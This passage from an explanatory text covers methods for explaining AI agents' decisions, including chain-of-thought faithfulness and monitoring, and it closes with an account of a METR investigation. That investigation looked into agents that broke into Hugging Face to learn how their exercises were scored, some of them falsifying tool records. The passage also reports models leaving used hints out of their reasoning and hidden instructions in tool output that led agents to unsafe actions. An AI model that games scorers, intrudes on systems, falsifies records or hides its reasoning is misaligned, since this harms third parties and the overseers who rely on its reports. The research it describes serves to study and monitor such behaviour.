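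Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without deciding beforehand what they were. AlphaZero combines its network with MCTS, and a 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes how they used the search tree. From one position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a worse line that it rejected. They ran the network on the positions along both, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that separates the two lines at every step $t$:

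$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations on the preferred and the rejected line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours directions that use few activations. Each direction is a candidate for a concept that is more present in the preferred line than in the rejected one.

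Most candidate concepts were no use to people, so the researchers kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied the lines AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. With so few participants, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style of play.

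AlphaZero's search supplied the possible futures, so these concepts are not evidence that its network plans internally. They do show that a tool for reading networks can work on the comparison between lines that is central to search. $v$, which is taken from the network, is a candidate answer to the contrastive question "Why this line rather than that one?" But this answer has no name, so a teacher can only convey it through examples, as the curling system did.

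### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, which makes them look reactive too. To test whether they plan, researchers have asked them for rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives a model the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," which it might continue with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The paper tests whether the model has chosen "night" before it starts the second line.

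*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning a rhyme into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the coming rhyme by the end of the first line. In backward planning, that representation shapes the words in between to lead up to the rhyme. The study found evidence of such planning across 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Lindsey and colleagues had found something similar in Anthropic's Claude Haiku.

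*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reached a more limited conclusion about the Qwen-3 family of models, which is that they plan forward, by choosing a rhyme in advance, but not backward, by choosing earlier words to lead up to it. The researchers changed the activations at the end of a couplet's first line to favour a different rhyme. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed both the second line's final word and the words before it. The researchers then gave an unaltered model the first line and the changed words, without the final one. If those words had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have tended to finish with it, but it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because they tested only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.

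The larger Qwen models thus pass the checks on prediction and intervention for a single rhyme, but the studies disagree about the check on consequences. A model that stores a sound and uses it when the line ends would pass the first two checks without working out how the line will reach it. *Where's the Plan?* uses separate terms for prediction and intervention. It calls a representation a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the rhyme from it, and a site a "causally active planning site" if replacing the activations there redirects the rhyme.

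### Reading the robot's route

If the delivery robot's network planned like the Sokoban agent's, an engineer could draw its intended route on a map before it moved. She could watch the left path appear and then fade, and edit the activations at the ditch to test whether it was responsible. She would learn what the robot expected and which alternative it dropped, which a saliency map can't show. Unlike Yau's belief maps, this method doesn't require keeping a special record during training. Yau's proof doesn't rule it out, because a network's activations can contain much more than its final value.

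The clearest results come from small networks in board-like environments. Taufeeque's Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters and Leela's has about 109 million. Both keep separate activations for each square, so researchers had a good idea where to look for a planned move. Language models are far larger and have no such square-by-square layout. In these couplet experiments, the plan that researchers have read and altered is the sound of one word.

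## Explaining language-model agents

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. Before turning right, it might write, "The left path is shorter, but on this ice I could slide into the ditch." The bystander learns which alternative the robot rejected and what it expected to happen there, without a separate explanation tool. But she can't tell from the sentence alone whether the robot turned right because of the ice.

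### Reasoning, tools and observations

A language-model agent works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool (a command that other software carries out, such as a flight search), reads the result and continues. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes the agent as a policy that chooses each action from the whole history so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

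The first observation, $o_0$, contains the agent's instructions or the user's request. Later observations contain tool results, retrieved documents and other feedback. The actions include tool calls and written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the history, so the model can use it when choosing later actions.

For example, an airline's agent might handle a request to move a flight to Friday like this:

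1. It writes that it must check whether the ticket allows changes.
2. It looks up the booking and finds that the ticket doesn't.
3. It writes that it could cancel and rebook or offer a refund, and that rebooking would cost the customer more.
4. It offers the refund.

The reasoning that a language-model agent writes out looks like the explicit deliberation that a reactive agent lacks. The network still maps the current history to the next piece of text, much as a reactive policy maps a state to an action, but over many pieces of text it can describe possible futures and compare them. The saved log also resembles the episodic memory that Langley and colleagues wanted agents to have, because it can show the alternatives the agent considered as well as what it did.

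### Checking the log against rules

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with checks of an agent's log. They began with a static task, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT. They altered the inputs slightly and measured how well the rankings of important features agreed before and after. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.86 for a simple linear classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network.

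For agents, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called TAU-bench and 33 web research tasks from another called AssistantBench. A language model, GPT-5, read the log of each run and judged whether the agent had broken any of six rules. It didn't see whether the run had succeeded. These are the results for the airline tasks:

| Rule | Broken in failed runs | Broken in successful runs |
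|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Act in line with the request | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Follow a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Choose suitable tools | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Notice errors and recover from them | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Use tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

An agent loses track of the state if, for example, it keeps planning around a booking it has already cancelled. Such errors were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The success rate was 73.5% in runs without such an error and 37.5% in runs with one, which is the 49% relative reduction that the paper's abstract reports.

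The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to success, a gap at least this large in this direction would appear about 1.7% of the time for any one rule, and there were six. The gap didn't recur in AssistantBench, where the judge found state-tracking errors in 45% of the failures and in one of the two successes. There, Chaduvula and colleagues instead emphasise poor tool choice, which occurred in 15 of 31 failures and in neither success. With only two successes, chance would produce that pattern 29% of the time.

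Withholding the outcome from the judge was a good precaution, since a judge told that a run failed may be more likely to report mistakes. A broken rule still doesn't show why a particular run failed. The judge also found poor error recovery in about two-thirds of the successful runs, and runs with incorrect tool use succeeded more often than runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's labels are partly subjective and that their evidence is mostly correlational. They conclude that checking logs consistently locates failures, but they report no comparison with human judgements of where each run went wrong.

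The comparison was also unfair to attribution methods. To apply SHAP to the airline runs, the paper reduced each run to six yes-or-no verdicts from the judge and trained a small model to predict success from them. SHAP was then run on that model, and it ranked acting in line with the request first and state tracking second. SHAP could not have found the faulty step in a run, because its input contained no steps. The static test measured only whether rankings were stable, so a method that returned the same ranking for every input would get a perfect score.

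Their practical proposal, which doesn't depend on this comparison, is that an explanation of a run should come with the evidence for it, such as tool results and changes of plan, and a check on its reliability, such as replaying the run.

### Attribution across a whole run

Other researchers have applied attribution to the log itself. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,349 runs and marked the earlier component of each that was the main cause of a certain action. In some of these runs, an agent took an unsafe action because of an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. One of their two methods removes each component $c_i$ from the log $\tau$ in turn and measures how much less likely the action $y$ becomes, averaged over the $|y|$ word pieces that make up the action:

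$$s_i = \frac{1}{|y|}\bigl[\log p(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y \mid \tau \setminus c_i)\bigr]$$

Removing components from the log is close to what LIME does when it deletes words from a text. This method ranked the labelled cause first in 54% of runs, compared with 37% for a method that reveals the log one component at a time. Earlier causes were harder to find. For unsafe actions, removing components found the cause 85% of the time when it came immediately before the action and 37% when it came earlier. Attribution can therefore point to a step in a particular run, though not very reliably. The labels are also open to dispute, since a language model helped to produce them and some runs have more than one plausible explanation.

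Looking for a single main cause of an agent's action may be a mistake. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action can combine several decisions with different origins. If an agent makes a payment, a company's policy may explain why it paid and an invoice may explain the amount. In the paper's method, the auditor therefore specifies which aspect of the action she is asking about, much as someone asking a contrastive question names the alternative.

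Researchers who want to know why a run failed usually give the whole log to a language model and ask which step introduced the error. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs the wrong count. The error occurred at step 16 and carried through to step 19. The language model has to compare steps with each other to find where the error began.

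In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether judges do this. On 311 runs of an agent in a text-based game, three language models named the faulty step 56% to 59% of the time. A simple classifier that looked at each step separately, and so could not compare steps, was right every time. The benchmark's failures came from deliberately inserted errors, and the classifier could recognize those steps by their wording. Two smaller models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when extra reasoning followed the faulty step. On 55 naturally occurring failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and a similar word-based classifier 20%.

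The three judges also relied heavily on the agent's written account of its reasoning. When Xu and Gao deleted this account from the logs, the judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points. Some of the drop was to be expected, because many of the inserted errors were in the reasoning. Still, the drop means that a judge's explanation may be only as good as the agent's account of its reasoning.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

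To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers secretly give a model a reason for its answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor thinks it is B.
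3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models mention the hints they use, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed the hints it used. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

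Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The rate of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) also finds that the rate depends on how the hint reaches the model.

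These rates are imprecise. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three automatic ways and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so part of the difference between studies may come from scoring. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

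A model can leave out a hint without giving a false reason, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. The robot's sentence about the ice may be true even if it omits a warning cone that also influenced the turn. But for an engineer who wants to know what the robot would do without the cone, the omission matters as much as a falsehood would.

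### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model can copy a professor's answer without working through the problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that such easy cases are weak evidence about harder ones. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it is incomplete. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than to an account of its own reasoning.

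METR (2025) gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. The robot could probably choose between two paths without writing anything, so its sentence about the ice is weak evidence of how it chose. If it had to plan a route with 20 stops and delivery times, and could only do so in writing, the text would have to contain much of the plan.

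The argument has limits. Not all of an agent's actions in a long run are hard, and an engineer may not know which ones required written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's need for written reasoning isn't enough to make monitoring work. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the link between the model's computation and its reasoning text from the link between the text and the action, and from the link between the action and the monitor. Success at one link doesn't establish the others. For example, a monitor may spot a plan in the text that the agent never follows.

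### A reasoning text and a search tree

The link from text to action is where written reasoning differs most from a search tree. MCTS picks its action by average or visit count, so anyone who changes those numbers enough changes the action. A language model instead chooses an action given both its latest reasoning $c_t$ and everything else in its history:

$$\text{search: } a_t = \arg\max_a Q(s_t,a) \qquad\quad \text{language model: } a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t, c_t)$$

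The second formula doesn't require the action to depend on $c_t$. The model may act on something in $H_t$ that the text doesn't mention, or choose the action first and then write a justification that fits it.

Researchers can test how much the text matters by changing it. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. An engineer could replace "on this ice I could slide" with "there is no ice" and see whether the robot turns left. If it does, the text influences the turn. If it still turns right, the result is harder to interpret, because the camera still shows ice and the model may have used the image to override the false text.

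If a search tree shows that the agent fell into the ditch in three of eight simulations, the algorithm ran those simulations. But a language model can write that it considered the left path and found it risky without having estimated any risk. Researchers have found internal signs of planning in language models, but so far mainly for rhymes, so they can't yet check such a statement against a plan inside the network.

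However, unlike averages and visit counts, the text can describe the robot's purpose, such as reaching the depot without falling. It is therefore valuable evidence for a goal-driven explanation, as long as other evidence supports it.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an early report by The Decoder, the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the exercises were scored.

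The explanation combines a goal with a false belief. The agents' goal was a passing score, but many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the exercises. They believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and reject such answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers. Given their belief, more answers would have been of limited use, while information about the scorer might have helped them get around the check.

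METR had several kinds of evidence for this:

- About 1,300 logs contained the agents' private reasoning, including their reasons for joining the attack.
- Agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, so the researchers could compare what an agent wrote privately with what it told others.
- The logs showed what agents did before and after joining. One important coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the exercises. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as one would expect if that was its purpose. But its log ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.
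- The researchers knew the instructions and how scoring really worked, which is how they could identify the agents' belief as false.

To measure motives, METR had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' logs | 89 |
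| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in the exercise | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the labels, about 60% of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or logs. The early account was therefore more incomplete than wrong. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's log for what it revealed about scoring. The researchers also had no time to check the labels carefully.

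It is thus fairly certain that most of these agents wanted information about the scorer, but much less certain that they wanted this more than they wanted to find solutions. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something useful. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Explaining such an agent's behavior by a single goal makes the agent look more purposeful than it was.

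The evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers had far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read logs, though the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. In about 7% of the logs, agents had deliberately falsified tool records. A search tree can't be falsified unless something outside the search alters it. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and they seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, which makes that reasoning somewhat more credible.

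Researchers could have tested the explanation directly by telling copies of the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If the explanation is right, those copies should submit their answers and leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

Confirming a motive would not explain why the agents cared so much about passing. Knobe and Malle would call that explanation the causal history of the agents' reasons, and it probably lies largely in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover both the motives and how training and deployment produced them. This investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.
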